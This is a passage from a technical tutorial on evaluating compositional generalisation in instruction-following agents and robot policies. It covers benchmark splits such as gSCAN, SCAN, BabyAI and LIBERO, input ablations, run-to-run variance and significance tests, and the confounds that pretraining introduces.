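The green and tomato parts cancel. Two combinations for each colour and each object are then enough to work out the rest, provided the combinations link all the words. Suppose a researcher paired red and green only with cats and cups, and blue and yellow only with balls and lamps. Every word would occur in two combinations, but nothing would connect the two halves, so the sum for "red ball" would remain unknown. Arranging the four objects in a circle and pairing each colour with a different pair of neighbours links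 all the words and still takes only eight combinations.

As the thresholds above show, real networks fall well short of this ideal because they form such additive representations only after training on most of the combinations.

### Variety of the right kind

More words help most when they are of the same kind as the withheld one. Moisio and colleagues showed this for whole phrases as well as single words. They used COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as objects of the verb, but the test used them as subjects. The researchers then expanded the training set with other ways of building a noun phrase, one after another, but never added the withheld case. Each row of the table includes the additions above it.

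| Added to the training set | Accuracy on the withheld case (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2 |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| Verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The first row is a control with a training set as large as the largest in the experiment. Adding more sentences alone did not help. Tenses add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases, and their small effect was well within the variation between runs.

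The SCAN experiments by Moisio and colleagues also qualify the claim that compound divergence measures difficulty. They built 120 versions of the training set with different numbers of invented words and patterns, and kept the test commands the same. Accuracy rose with compound divergence, the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues had found, and it also rose with atom divergence.

For example, suppose a researcher takes the split of the 64 commands that withholds one object for each colour, and adds four more verbs to the training set only. The agent now has more evidence that verbs, colours and objects combine freely, so the test probably becomes easier. But the new verbs take up half of the training set, so each old verb has a smaller share. This raises the atom divergence of the verbs from 0 to 0.29 and the compound divergence of the colour-verb pairs from 0 to 0.07. In the experiments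 of Keysers and colleagues, by contrast, a higher divergence mostly meant that the test contained more unfamiliar combinations. Divergence is therefore a fair way to compare tests that share a vocabulary and have training sets of similar variety, but not to compare grammars of different sizes.

When the size of the training set is fixed, adding variety can also lower accuracy. In SCAN with 10 invented verbs, adding 90 new sentence patterns raised accuracy on the withheld "jump" commands from 3% to 14%. With 90 invented verbs, the same patterns lowered it from 93% to 76%, because the agent had fewer examples of each verb. A researcher with a limited number of training episodes should first add words of the same kind as the withheld one, and add other kinds of variety only while the score on ordinary commands stays high.

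## Scoring the runs and finding the cause of a failure

An agent that fails on withheld commands may have ignored the command, gone to the wrong object, or gone to the right object and done the wrong thing with it. It may also have learned too little to do well on any command. Checking the scores in the right order keeps a researcher from attributing an unrelated failure to the withheld words.

### The order of checks

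The score on the random split is the first one to check. In gSCAN, every command in this split also occurs in training, paired on average with more than 170 different scenes, so only the scene is new. The recurrent network of Ruis and colleagues got 97.69% of these cases right, so its score of 0% on south-west targets can't come from a general inability to follow commands. The flat policy in Playground hadn't mastered even its training commands, so its low score on the withheld ones shows little about new combinations.

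The ordinary commands in the comparison should be of the same kind as the withheld ones. With GECA, the gSCAN network scored 85.99% on pushing size-3 squares and 86.72% on "push" commands in the random split, so the new combination lowered its score by less than a point. Comparing 85.99% with 97.69% would make the drop look much larger.

A high score on ordinary commands can also be misleading if the scenes vary too little. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) examined ten LIBERO tasks in which a robot picks up a named object. In six of them, the object starts in the same place in all 50 standard scenes. The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and, to exclude impossible tasks, kept only the task and placement combinations where a separate robot model succeeded at least 75% of the time. Two models, X-VLA and π0.5, each succeeded in about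 98% of the standard scenes. With the objects moved, X-VLA succeeded 22.1% of the time and π0.5 89.5%. In a simulated grammar world, a scripted agent that knows every object's position can check whether a new scene is solvable.

The next step is to work out the chance level for each form of command. Random actions are a weak baseline because they almost never complete a task. In *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household tasks, an agent that acted at random scored 0%. A more demanding baseline picks one of the objects at random and does everything else correctly, as in the chance levels for gSCAN's red squares. The network scored 52.92% on "the square", where chance is 50%, and 27.13% on "the small square", where chance is 8.33%. The second result is better relative to chance because it covers about 21% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 6% for the first, but both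 scores varied widely between runs.

The held-out splits are worth looking at only after this, and one at a time. Qiu and colleagues' Transformer averaged about 60% over gSCAN's seven tests of new combinations, but it scored at least 99% on four of them and at most 22.2% on the other three. A network that scored about 60% on every test would have the same average but would need a different fix.

### Withholding the command or the scene

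An agent can beat chance while ignoring either the command or the scene. A researcher can test for this by removing the command and keeping the scene, then doing the reverse.

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) retrained published navigation networks with one input replaced by zeros, which left each network's design and size unchanged. In one task, the agent started at a random point in a simulated kitchen and had to approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave, depending on the question it received. Every version of the network also received its own previous action and a list of available moves. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

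| What the network received | Rooms from training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Command and scene | 77.7 | 18.1 |
| Scene only | 35.6 | 7.5 |
| Command only | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Baseline of random actions | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The network without the command scored 35.6%, well above the random baseline. But if the three targets were equally common, an agent that always walked to the fridge would succeed a third of the time, so this network had probably learned to find kitchen appliances. The full network scored 77.7%, which shows that it used the command.

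In a second task, the agent followed written directions through images of real homes. In new homes, the network without the images succeeded 22.1% of the time and the full network 19.6%, so the images did not help. During training, both had followed the correct route regardless of the moves they predicted. When Thomason and colleagues instead let the networks follow their own predicted moves during training, the full network succeeded 21.8% of the time, the one without the images 13.9% and the one without the directions 13.3%. The effect of removing an input therefore depends on how the network was trained. Thomason and colleagues recommend removing each input in turn, because many papers had removed only one.

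On some benchmarks, a model trained without commands does almost as well as one trained with them, so the scores can hardly measure how well a robot understands commands. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without commands succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with commands.

Removing the command from an agent that has already trained is cheaper, and it answers a different question, namely whether this particular agent uses the command. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares three robot models on the LIBERO tasks in which the robot picks up a named object:

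| Model | Success with the command (%) | Success with a null command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT evidently recognised the task from the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar result for this model with a blank command. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given a meaningless string of letters as its command still picked up the salad dressing, as it had in training. It also reached for the bottle's usual spot after the researchers removed the bottle.

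SmolVLA's score of zero may mean only that it depends on the command's exact wording. Its success fell by 31.8 points when Ide and colleagues ended normal commands with two extra ordinary words that named no object, direction or action. A blank command is also unfamiliar, so it may disrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to understanding. Removing the image is a weak test for the same reason. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot model's movements for different commands became hard to tell apart without the image, but the same happened when the model received the wrong image of the same scene.

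Swapping the command avoids this problem. Ide and colleagues used ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene and gave each episode the command from a different task. The models they tested completed the commanded task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes, and none completed the original task. This test is easy to set up in a command grammar because most rooms allow several familiar commands.

In the room with a red cup, a red tomato and a blue cup, an agent that isn't given the command should take the red cup about one time in three. If it does much better, something in the scene reveals the target, perhaps because the program always puts the target nearest to the agent. An agent that isn't shown the scene should almost never succeed. If it does, the object positions probably repeat across runs.

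### How much the scores vary

Three runs that scored 10%, 70% and 85% would have almost exactly the average and standard deviation that Ruis and colleagues report for yellow squares, 54.96 ± 39.39. The average would describe none of them. With GECA the result was 34.92 ± 39.30, also over three runs. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. It uses

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

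where m is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs in each group. Here t is 20.04 / 32.1, or about 0.62. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear more than half the time (p ≈ 0.57), so the scores cannot rank them. For GECA's improvement on red squares, t is 4.2 and p is about 0.04. These p-values are rough, because the test works best when scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to tell.

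Colas and colleagues trained ten agents per condition in most of their Playground experiments, each from a different random seed, and gave each agent 30 episodes per command. They used Welch's test with a threshold of 0.05. Agents that composed their own goals averaged 76% and agents that did not averaged 51%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups and a p-value of 0.00005. With three agents per condition and the same averages and standard deviations, p would have been about 0.04. Some of their graphs show the standard error, which with ten runs is about a third of the standard deviation, so readers have to check which one a "±" stands for.

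The number of episodes sets a separate limit. Suppose one agent succeeds in 23 of 30 episodes. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is now the observed success rate, n the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 23 out of 30, it runs from 59% to 88%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give a range of zero width.

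This interval measures only chance variation between the episodes of one trained agent. With 10,000 test scenes, it would shrink to about one point on either side of a score of 55%, yet the gSCAN runs on yellow squares differed by tens of points. A claim about a training method therefore needs many runs, because many episodes from one trained agent support a claim only about that agent. Pooling ten agents' episodes as if one agent had produced them makes the interval too narrow.

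Variation between runs also makes it hard to compare papers. Moisio and colleagues repeated an experiment on COGS for which the published accuracy was 24.7%. Their average was 32.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. The two results are compatible, but a single run could easily have given 15% or 50%. Listing every run's score takes one line of a table and shows whether a few runs succeeded while the others failed.

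When two trained agents face identical scenes, a paired test uses the data better. McNemar's test counts only the scenes in which one agent succeeds and the other fails. Suppose one agent succeeds in 23 of 30 scenes and the other in 18. If they differed on only five scenes and the first agent succeeded in all five, p is 0.06. If they differed on 19, with the first agent succeeding in 12 and the second in 7, the totals are the same but p is 0.36. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 800 paired robot trials, in which every version of the system started from the same scenes.

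### Finding the object and carrying out the action

Zhang and colleagues write a robot's success as a product:

P(success) = P(reaching the right object) × P(completing the action, having reached it)

An agent that reaches the right object in 60% of episodes and completes the action in 90% of those succeeds in 54% of episodes overall. An agent with the two figures reversed has the same success rate, but the first agent needs to understand object phrases better, while the second needs more practice with the action.

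The attention weights that Ruis and colleagues recorded for gSCAN help to separate failures to find the target from failures to produce the route. In the errors on commands that called a circle of size 2 small, attention was highest on the target only 4% of the time, so the network had almost never located it, as with yellow squares. When the target lay to the south-west, attention went to the correct cell, so the network had found the target but could not produce the route.

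Attention weights are indirect evidence, because a network may attend to an object without acting on it. Some networks also have no attention weights. Any simulator can record which object the agent approached first and where it stopped. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded on 94.0% of trained tasks but only 39.0% of tasks that recombined familiar objects, destinations and scenes or introduced an unfamiliar object. They then moved the robot's arm to a suitable position near the correct object and let the unchanged model continue. Over eight recombined tasks, the share of successful grasps rose from 64.5% to 95.8%. The model could still grasp, so most of the failed grasps came from going to the wrong place or approaching badly.

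The same correction showed a different cause of failure in two other models, which rarely completed the action even when guided to the right place. OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in only 2 of 50 trials with a moka pot, against 49 of 50 for π0.5. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) also attributes much of the problem to execution. In its tests, most robot models built on pretrained vision-language models chose the right intention 80% to 100% of the time, but their success on the whole task dropped sharply. The two studies changed different things between training and test, so both findings can be right.

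A setting outside the model can also cause failures that look like failures of understanding. Robot models predict several actions at once and carry out a fixed number of them before observing the scene again. Ide and colleagues' tests used a default of 50 for π0.5. When they reduced it to ten, success on the moved objects rose from 40.2% to 89.5% with no further training. X-VLA's score hardly changed.

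### Recognising success and achieving it

The network that judges success in Playground needs its own score, and Colas and colleagues use F1. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted scenes that are real successes, with recall, the share of real successes that the network accepts.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 20 of 100 scenes show a success and the judge accepts 25 scenes, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. The Playground judge had an F1 of 0.98 on training commands and 0.64 (standard deviation 0.22) on withheld ones. Colas and colleagues trained the judge separately for that measurement, on 50,000 episodes from an already trained agent. They scored the actions by success rate, which is on a different scale, so an F1 of 0.64 can't be meaningfully compared with a success rate of 51%.

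An agent can recognise success without achieving it. With Playground's plants, for example, the judge was already right while the agent still brought the wrong supply half the time. Conversely, an agent that carries water to everything will grow plants even if its judge cannot identify plants.

Judging errors matter more when the agent trains on the judge's rewards. A judge that accepts food for plants would teach the agent the wrong behaviour, while one that misses some successes would mainly slow learning. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, so researchers should report precision and recall separately for each kind of command.

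The table matches common symptoms with the test that is most likely to settle their cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on the random split | Too little training | Train for longer or on fewer commands before testing withheld ones |
| High score on the random split, low score once objects move | Memorised positions | Train again with random positions |
| Score without the command well above chance | The scene gives away the target | Look for regularities in where the program puts the target |
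| Score at chance on a withheld phrase | The agent ignores one of the words | Score scenes separately by which word the distractor shares |
| Score below chance on a withheld phrase | The agent has learned to avoid the object | Remove the object from the training scenes and train again |
| Runs that differ by tens of points | The result depends on the random seed | Train more agents and list each score |
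| Wrong object, but success when the agent starts beside the right one | The agent cannot match the phrase to the object | Test the colour word and the noun separately |
| Right object, wrong actions | Training lacks the required sequence | Search the training set for the same pattern of actions |
| The judge is right, but the agent fails | The agent has not practised the behaviour | Let it practise on the judge's rewards |
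| Both the judge and the agent fail | A word has no learned meaning | Check that the word occurs in training |

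## Testing agents built on pretrained models

The agent in Playground had never encountered the phrase "red tree", because the simulated partner was its only source of language. A language model pretrained on much of the web has encountered red trees in descriptions of autumn. Its pretraining text also included the fact that plants need water, so it can bring the right supply for "grow any plant" even if the researcher removes every command about growing plants from the training commands.

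Many agents now start from a pretrained model, whose prior knowledge confounds tests of generalisation. An agent that succeeds on a withheld command may have combined words it practised separately, or it may already have known the combination from pretraining. Researchers usually cannot search the pretraining data to find out. Failures are easier to interpret, because prior knowledge can explain a failure only if it contradicts the rules of the simulated world.

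### Ways to keep a withheld combination new

The easiest control is to test the pretrained model before it has practised anything in the simulated world. Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, did this in BabyAI with Llama-3-8B, which succeeded 17% of the time before training. If the model already scores high on the withheld commands, the experiment cannot show what it learned from training. A low score is harder to interpret. Pouplin and colleagues found that, before training, the model gave a high probability to the action "move forward" even when the agent faced a wall, so it may have failed at commands it understood.

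Beyond this control, a researcher can change what the agent has to learn:

| Remedy | What is new to the agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | The meanings of the words | The agent has to learn every word in the simulated world, and people find the commands hard to read |
| Reversed rules | The consequences of actions | A failure may come from old knowledge or from not learning the new rule |
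| Withholding in the action data only | The behaviour, but not the phrase | A success does not show that the training taught the combination |

Invented words remove less prior knowledge than they seem to. Suppose "zorp" means red and "miv" means cat. A model that knows English can guess that "grasp zorp miv" asks for a miv with the property zorp, because English puts adjectives before nouns. It still has to learn the two meanings, but it already has the rule that combines them. Changing the word order too would help only a little, since a model trained on web text has also read languages that put the adjective after the noun. Researchers should generate new strings instead of borrowing "dax" or "wug", which occur in many articles about language learning.

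Current language models can work with meaningless names when the environment supplies the information they need. Lai, Li and Liu (2026), in *Think Once, Act Fast*, tested three models on TextCraft, a text game in which the agent looks up recipes and crafts a requested item. The items had arbitrary names such as "a1_i2". All three models completed all 150 tasks whose recipes were two to four levels deep, the same depths as in training. When the recipes were five or six levels deep, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 82.0% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 62.0% and Qwen3.8-27B 55.3%. These scores don't show how much familiar names would have helped, because there was no matching set of tasks with ordinary names.

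*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), by Sun, Williams and Hupkes, compares real and invented words in SCAN. It measures how closely two tests agree when they rank the same models, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. The "turn left" split and a version of it that uses random strings score only 0.23, so the models that did best with English words were often not the ones that did best with random strings.

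Reversed rules need more planning because the agent must be able to learn them in training. Suppose that food makes plants grow and water does not. If a researcher withheld all commands about growing plants, as Colas and colleagues did, nothing in training would reveal the new rule, and the test would be unfair. The agent therefore has to practise growing some plants, such as roses and cacti, before it is tested on trees in a room that contains both food and water. An agent that brings food has extended the new rule to another plant, while one that brings water is relying on ordinary knowledge.

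This test works only with real names. A pretrained agent can extend the rule because it has learned from text that a tree and a rose are both plants. If the tree had an invented name, the agent could only guess whether it was a plant. So a researcher should not combine invented names with reversed rules, even though each removes a different part of the agent's prior knowledge.

Withholding a combination only from the action data tests whether a model that already knows the words can turn that knowledge into behaviour it has never practised. Robot studies usually use this design because researchers cannot remove "apple" or "basket" from a large model's pretraining, but they can choose never to record a demonstration of putting an apple in a basket.

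### Language-model agents in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, on 25,000 Little-Zoo goals for 500,000 episodes, with eight random seeds. With MAGELLAN, their method for choosing which goals to practise, the agent reached at least 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal: grasping, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. They also tested agents on goals that did not appear in training.

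These goals are less new than they sound. A Little-Zoo goal includes both the command and the room, and Gaven and colleagues drew the test goals in the same way as the training goals. A typical test therefore gives the agent a familiar command in an unfamiliar room, as in a random split. Carnivores are the most demanding case, because training includes only about 25 of the 5,184 possible carnivore goals (six carnivores × six herbivores × six plants × 24 orders of the four objects).

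Gaven and colleagues do not tabulate the agent's success on the new goals. They tabulate the gap between its actual success and the success that each method predicted for it, averaged over the whole of training. One of the methods, Online-ALP, keeps a separate record for every goal and predicts zero for any goal the agent has not practised. Its error is therefore the agent's actual success rate:

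| Kind of goal | Average success on new goals with Online-ALP |
|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 98% |
| Grow a plant | 78% |
| Grow a herbivore | 34% |
| Grow a carnivore | 0% |

These averages understate what a better-trained agent can do, because they include the early part of training and the agents never learned to grow carnivores. With MAGELLAN, the average gap between predicted and actual success was at most 8 points for the first three kinds of goal but 30 points for carnivores, mostly because MAGELLAN overestimated the agent's success on the new goals. Gaven and colleagues conclude that their agents do not generalise perfectly.

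The small model's common sense was of limited use before further training. In one variant, the researchers froze the pretrained model's representation of each goal, and MAGELLAN had to predict success from it. The agent learned to grasp objects and grow plants but never mastered the goals involving animals. It mastered all four kinds of goal when MAGELLAN could adjust the representation.

A stricter test would withhold from training every goal about growing one carnivore, such as the coyote. A model that knows what coyotes eat could feed the coyote a herbivore at once. If the same animal had an invented name, the agent would have to find its food by elimination.

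### Language-model agents in BabyAI

Pouplin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 500 BabyAI goals, such as "pick up the red ball", and tested it on 100 goals with different meanings. They also changed the rooms' contents and layout. For comparison, they trained a smaller network from scratch on the same behaviour. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Rooms | Goals | Llama-3-8B after training | Network trained from scratch |
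|---|---|---|---|
| From training | From training | 65 | 69 |
| New | From training | 53 | 45 |
| From training | New | 55 | 15 |
| New | New | 45 | 16 |

The pretrained model lost about ten points on new goals, and the network trained from scratch lost most of its ability. But the new goals differ from the old ones in wording as well as meaning, because Pouplin and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase BabyAI's original commands. Some failures of the network trained from scratch may therefore come from unknown words, like the Playground agent's failure on "flower", and we cannot tell from the table which ones come from failing to combine familiar words.

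The second experiment isolates one kind of novelty much better. In type A rooms, the agent practised picking up a box, and in type B rooms, it practised opening a door. Type C rooms required it to open a door and then pick up the box behind it. The untrained model never succeeded in type C, and neither did an agent trained on only type A or only type B. An agent trained on both succeeded 60% of the time. Since the untrained model scored zero, knowledge from the web alone cannot explain this result, and the two skills must have come from the training.

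Such tests are often too easy for stronger models. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with five BabyAI tasks but dropped four because GPT-5.4-mini already scored at the ceiling on them with no training in the environment. In the remaining task, the agent has to pick up one object and then go to another, and the model succeeded about 67% of the time. A second copy of the model then studied records of earlier attempts and wrote small programs for recurring routines. With these programs, the agent succeeded on nearly 100% of new episodes while producing about an eighth as much text. Its earlier failures probably had more to do with navigation and keeping track of progress than with the words of the command.

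Lai and colleagues built a BabyAI split with unseen colour-object pairs. It has 200 training episodes, 150 test episodes with new maps, and 150 test episodes that also contain withheld pairs and withheld instruction sequences. Each set divides its episodes equally among five kinds of task. The first three models in the table are language models, and StartLux-27B is a faster model that picks an action from a list without writing out its reasoning.

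| Model | New maps only (%) | Withheld pairs and sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.7 | 64.0 |
| StartLux-27B | 36.0 | 40.0 |

DeepSeek scored 19 points higher on the withheld pairs, a gap far too large to be chance with 150 episodes in each set. Qwen scored 15 points lower, which is also unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.004). If the withheld pairs were the main difficulty, both models should have done worse on them. The two test sets probably differ in some other way, such as the length of the routes.

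The design also changes both the pairs and the sequences, so even a consistent drop would not show which one caused it. The pairs were missing only from the 200 training episodes, and the pretraining data for all the models presumably mentioned yellow boxes.

A researcher could generate every test map twice, with a familiar colour-object pair in one version and a withheld pair in the other, keeping the positions and the order of the instructions unchanged. The route would then be the same in both versions, and McNemar's test could compare each model's results on them map by map. For pretrained models, the pairs should also use invented colour or object names, which the agent learns during training.

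### Recombining what a robot has practised

Robot policies such as π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT start with a pretrained vision-language model, which provides knowledge of words and images, and are then trained on recorded demonstrations to learn movements. Their designers hope that the robot can follow commands that combine words in ways not found in the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues, whose failure analysis separated finding the right object from handling it, tested this hope on LIBERO. They took familiar tasks and changed one thing in each: the object's destination, the object itself, or the scene. In a further group of tasks, the robot had to move an object it had never handled. Each group has four tasks with 50 trials each. The trained-tasks column covers ten unchanged tasks. All figures are percentages of successful trials.

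| Model | Trained tasks | New destination | Different object | Unpractised object | Different scene | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 34.5 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 39.0 |

The average combines different kinds of novelty. In the tests with a different scene, three of the models fail almost completely even though the robot has practised the instruction, so language cannot be the main cause of those failures. The tests with a new destination or a different object are the closest to the withheld combinations in a command grammar. On those eight tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 7.5% of the time and π0.5 about 33%.

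Surprisingly, three of the four models did better with an object they had never handled than with a familiar object in a new role. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern on a real robot arm. After practising five tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 43 of 50 trials on those tasks, 8 of 20 with an unpractised object, and only 7 of 80 with new pairings of familiar things. A likely reason is that the models still associate familiar objects with their old roles. In their recordings, the robot goes to the object or place it was used to, regardless of the instruction.

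Their remedy, ReGuide, leaves the policy unchanged and adds a program around it. At each decision, the program does the following:

1. It identifies which object or place the instruction refers to, and where that is.
2. It works out from the policy's next planned movements which object or place the arm is heading for.
3. If the two differ, or if the arm stops making progress, it moves the arm to a position near the correct object. It takes this position from the original demonstrations.
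4. It hands control back to the policy, which carries out the grasp or the release.

With exact object positions from the simulator, ReGuide raised average success over the four changes from 14.0% to 70.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 13.0% to 69.1% for GR00T N1.7 and from 39.0% to 94.5% for π0.5. Success on the trained tasks changed by at most 0.8 points. Exact positions make the problem easier than it would be in a kitchen. When the program had to find objects from images instead, π0.5 reached 87.5%. On the real robot arm, which also used cameras, combined successes on the new pairings and unpractised objects rose from 15 to 90 out of 100 trials.

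Moving the arm above the right object and destination accounted for 29.5 of the 55.5 points that π0.5 gained. The policy's own skill also mattered, since success fell from 94.5% to 38.1% when Zhang and colleagues replaced its movements after the handover with a fixed routine that lowers the hand and closes it. Because ReGuide matches words to objects for the policy, the gain estimates how much of the loss comes from that step and from a poor approach. It does not show that the policy has learned to understand new pairings.

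Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute the weakness to an imbalance in the demonstrations. A recording contains hundreds of images and movements but only one sentence, so a network can predict most movements from the images and ignore the words. Xu and colleagues first trained the movement-producing part of the network on images alone, then introduced the instructions. They tested the trained network on *LIBERO-PRO*, where one set of tests swaps the positions of objects and another names a different object in the same scene. The table gives the average success over four groups of tasks.

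| Model | Positions swapped (%) | Different object named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| APT, with the language part trained further | 27 | 28 |

APT improves on π0.5 almost entirely in the tests that require the robot to use the words, but it still fails nearly three times out of four. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 187 of its 195 successes came from a single scene, the one in which the demonstrations had covered ten different instructions. In other scenes, a model could largely predict the task from the image alone. The pick, place and press experiments also showed the value of covering pairs, though here the important pairs are of scene and instruction.

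### Letting a language model move the robot

Language models can also control a robot directly, by calling tools that locate objects and move the hand. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to measure a model's knowledge separately from its ability to act. They gave Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that takes text and images, 120 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms. Its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of the scenes, but it completed only 8.3% of the tasks because 36% of its movement commands were correct.

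Pikus and colleagues then trained it on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as lifting, stacking and moving objects, none of which is among the 120. They used no real robot data. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Model | 120 simulated tasks | Real robot, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B before training | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B after training | 74.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra with the same tools | 72.2 | 96.7 |
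| MolmoAct2, a robot policy | – | 33.3 |

After training, 85% of the model's movement commands were correct. In more than 90% of scenes, it chose the same objects, destinations and order as before training, so training had changed its movements but had little effect on how it interpreted the task. On the real robot, it could place a test tube upright in a rack, although neither object appeared in training.

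The comparison with MolmoAct2 resembles a test with a withheld preposition. That policy put a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all three trials, but failed all three times when told to put it *behind* the bowl, and often put it inside. It also started from a pretrained model, so it had presumably read the word "behind" many times. For the trained Qwen model, success with such a word shows that it can connect existing knowledge to new movements. It does not show whether the 40 tasks taught the model to combine words, because they did not need to teach it that.

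The choice of tools also affects an agent's success rate. With a different set of tools, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 36.7% of the real trials. A researcher who compares a language-model agent with another system on withheld commands should therefore give both the same tools. Otherwise, any difference in their results may be due to the tools alone.

### Ordinary wording

In a command grammar, a request for a red cup always has the same form, such as "grasp red cup". People might instead ask for "that red mug" or say "hand me the cup, the red one". A high score on the grammar's commands would be of little practical use if an agent could not follow the same requests in different words.

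LIBERO-Para, a set of tests from 2026, measures this for robots. It takes the ten LIBERO tasks that share a single scene and keeps the starting positions and success checks, but rewords the instructions. Of its 4,092 episodes, 870 reword the action, 259 reword the object and 2,963 reword both. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, list success rates for models that had practised only the original wording:

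| Model | Original wording (%) | Reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |

The best and worst models differ by only 1.2 points on the original wording but by almost 30 on the reworded instructions, and the two rankings are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.1. Five models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the scores on the original wording clearly did not predict VLA-Adapter's fall. SmolVLA, which also scored zero with a null command, dropped from 72.0% to 4.5%. This supports the suspicion that the zero came from dependence on exact wording.

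Yin and Zhang looked for the cause in VLA-Adapter. They compared the movement it planned for a reworded instruction with its movements for all ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so much of the meaning had survived the rewording. Replacing only one layer's internal representation of the reworded instruction with that of the original raised success from 60% to 96%. The part of the network that produces movements had evidently adapted to the exact representations of the training instructions.

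They therefore gave the network a separate, frozen language encoder and retrained the movement part from scratch on only the original instructions. On reworded instructions, VLA-Adapter's success rate rose from 46.8% to 70.9%, while π0.5's, which was already fairly high, rose from 73.6% to 75.6%.

How much performance drops depends on how researchers reword the instructions. Xu and colleagues changed verbs and nouns in instructions to a real robot, and swapped objects between tasks. Neither π0.5 nor their own model lost much when all the objects were familiar and the robot received one instruction at a time. In contrast, π0.5 dropped 26 points on LIBERO-Para, where most rewordings change both the action and the object, and all ten tasks share a scene that gives no hint of what to do.

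Following joined instructions was much harder for π0.5. Xu and colleagues combined two tasks, each of which the robot could do more than 80% of the time, into one prompt to put a tea bag in a box, close the box, and then put a pepper on a plate. The robot nearly always failed, typically because it tried to put everything into the box. BabyAI's joining words test the same ability, and researchers can add such commands to a grammar without recording new demonstrations.

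Tests that include reworded instructions can rank models differently. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para for robot models not trained on its paraphrases. The top model on LIBERO-Para had the third-best average on *LIBERO-Plus*, which varies lighting, camera position, layout and other conditions as well as language. The model with the best average on *LIBERO-Plus* ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para. On language variations alone, OpenVLA-OFT averages 79.5% on *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 64.7% on LIBERO-Para, but the higher average includes 99.0% on a group of tasks that the model can do almost without instructions. On the ten tasks that LIBERO-Para uses, the model scores 53.2% with the *LIBERO-Plus* language variations.

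Changing an instruction by degrees is more informative than testing a single kind of paraphrase. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot starts in the scene of one task and receives the instruction for another, so each episode shows whether the robot follows the scene or the words. The instruction comes in six versions: the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words alone, the sentence with its letters replaced at random, and an empty string. The random-letter version tests how the robot responds to nonsense. It can't replace a test with invented words, because the robot has had no chance to learn what the strings mean.

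### Whether benchmarks agree

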